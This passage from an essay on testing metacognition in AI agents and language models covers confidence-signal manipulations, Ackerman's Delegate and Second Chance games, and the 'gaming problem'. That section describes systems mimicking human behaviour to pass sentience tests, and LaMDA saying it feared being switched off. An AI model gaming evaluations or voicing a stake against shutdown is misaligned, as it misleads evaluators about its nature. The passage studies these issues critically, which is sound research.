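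Even a probe that passes this check may find information the agent never uses to judge itself. The dot-sorting network has to contain its noisy reading to choose a button, and a probe can estimate the chance of an error from that reading even if the network never does. A probe's failure is also weak evidence, because a simple classifier can miss information that the network stores in a complicated form.

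The researcher therefore has to change the signal and watch what the agent does. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* cites an experiment by Komura and colleagues in which monkeys judged the direction of motion and could decline to answer. Neuron activity in the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, was related to how likely a monkey was to decline. When the team silenced these neurons with a drug, the monkeys declined more often but judged motion just as accurately.

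A researcher can change a network's confidence signal in two ways. Lowering the signal by the same amount on every trial should make the agent decline more often, as Komura's monkeys did. Swapping the signals between trials should leave the agent declining 30% of the time, but it would no longer decline the right trials, so its accuracy on chosen trials should fall from 85% to 75%. Cai and colleagues' magnetic pulses had a similar effect on how long their monkeys waited. With either change, accuracy on forced trials should stay at 75%. If it falls, the researcher has damaged the agent's sight or memory along with its confidence.

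As a control, the researcher should make random changes of the same size, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent. But a signal could pass all these checks and still be an estimate of the reward for answering. To check for this, the researcher can repeat the skill-change test and see whether the signal falls when the agent makes more mistakes and stays level when only the payoffs get worse.

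### Animal tests for language models

Christopher Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, adapts animal tests to score what language models do instead of what they report. Ackerman first recorded how 17 models from 2024 and 2025 answered questions about difficult science and obscure facts, then used the same questions in the tests.

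In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or pass it to an imaginary teammate, and it aims to maximise the team's correct answers. It is first shown how the teammate did on 50 other questions. A model that can tell what it knows should delegate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman measured how closely these decisions followed the model's earlier success, after removing the influence of visible cues such as topic and length. The correlation was never above about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. It reached nearly 0.5 when he replaced the model's earlier success with the uncertainty in its earlier output probabilities. Newer models generally did better. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team beat both the model alone and the teammate alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

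The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question again, without its earlier answer, and is told that the answer was wrong. It has to give a different one, so it must work out what it would have said and avoid it. For comparison, Ackerman told models that their answer had been lost and asked them to choose again. Many changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong than when told the answer had been lost, though at best about half as often as they should have.

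A model could also change more answers by choosing at random, picking implausible options or making its choices noisier. Ackerman could exclude all three on both sets of multiple-choice questions only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In an earlier report on the games, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, he tested whether models were picking implausible options. When they changed an answer, four models switched to their original second choice between 44% and 73% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three remaining options. However, models were more likely to change answers they had been unsure of, which fits poorly with self-knowledge because a model that can anticipate its answers should find the confident ones easiest to avoid.

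The Delegate Game covers part of the first two steps in the sequence for RL agents. Ackerman used different questions and controlled statistically for their visible features, which is weaker than repeating one stimulus because he could have missed a feature. He also ran a version in which models decided whether to delegate before they had to answer, much like Hampton's monkeys. The effect was smaller but mostly remained. He didn't change the models' skill or their internal signals, though both changes would be possible with open-weight models and would show more than another set of questions.

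### The gaming problem

Ackerman avoided self-reports because of the "gaming problem", which the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe in an essay carried by YFile (2023). A system games a test for sentience, the capacity to feel, when it uses human-generated training data to mimic behaviour that persuades people it is sentient. It can do this without intending to deceive. Their example is LaMDA, a Google language model that told an engineer it was afraid of being switched off. LaMDA's training text was full of convincing descriptions of fear, so its statement isn't evidence of feeling in the way a person's would be.

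A language model can learn from human data how to seem sentient. Andrews and Birch think that animals avoid this problem, because an octopus has not learned from such data. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) attributes the difference to the training objective. A language model learned to describe pain by imitating people who feel it, whereas nobody supposes that an animal learned its reactions to pain by copying others. The same reasoning applies to expressions of doubt.

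One response, which the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed for tests of consciousness, is to test only systems that have never encountered the relevant human material. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) points out the difficulty for language models, which presumably need this material to understand the questions but could also use it to imitate the answers. An agent without language avoids this problem because researchers can teach it the task with rewards, as they do with monkeys, instead of asking it questions.

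Removing text doesn't remove all human influence, though. Andrews and Birch describe a robotic patient at Imperial College London that helps doctors practise examinations. When it registers pressure, it produces a pained face modelled on human reactions. It could do this without language, but its expressions are not evidence that it feels pain. Dreamer 4 learned from human play, so any hesitation it shows may also be copied from people.

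A researcher can check whether an agent has copied human hesitation by finding situations that are easy for people but hard for the agent, and the reverse. If the agent hesitates where people would, it has probably copied them, but imitation is a poor explanation if it hesitates where it tends to fail. Ackerman used a related control, asking models how many college-educated people would know each answer and then controlling for that estimate when analysing the models' decisions.

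An agent that learns only by self-play, such as the Generals.io player, has no human behaviour to copy, so the gaming problem as Andrews and Birch define it does not arise unless the agent's designers build in a display of doubt. But the agent could still learn to pass a particular test. Yamato and colleagues' networks evolved on the opt-out task for about 900 generations, with 300 trials in each, so their success at it shows little about what they would do on other tasks.

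Training on a test can still produce a real ability. If an agent practised with many levels of motor noise, it might learn to monitor its own slips because doing so brought more reward. But it might also learn a narrow rule, such as declining more often after the pointer has missed, and the original test could no longer distinguish the two. The researcher would need to change the agent's skill in a way it had never encountered, such as by adding a delay between command and movement that makes it miss moving targets. The researcher could check the training record to see whether the change was new.
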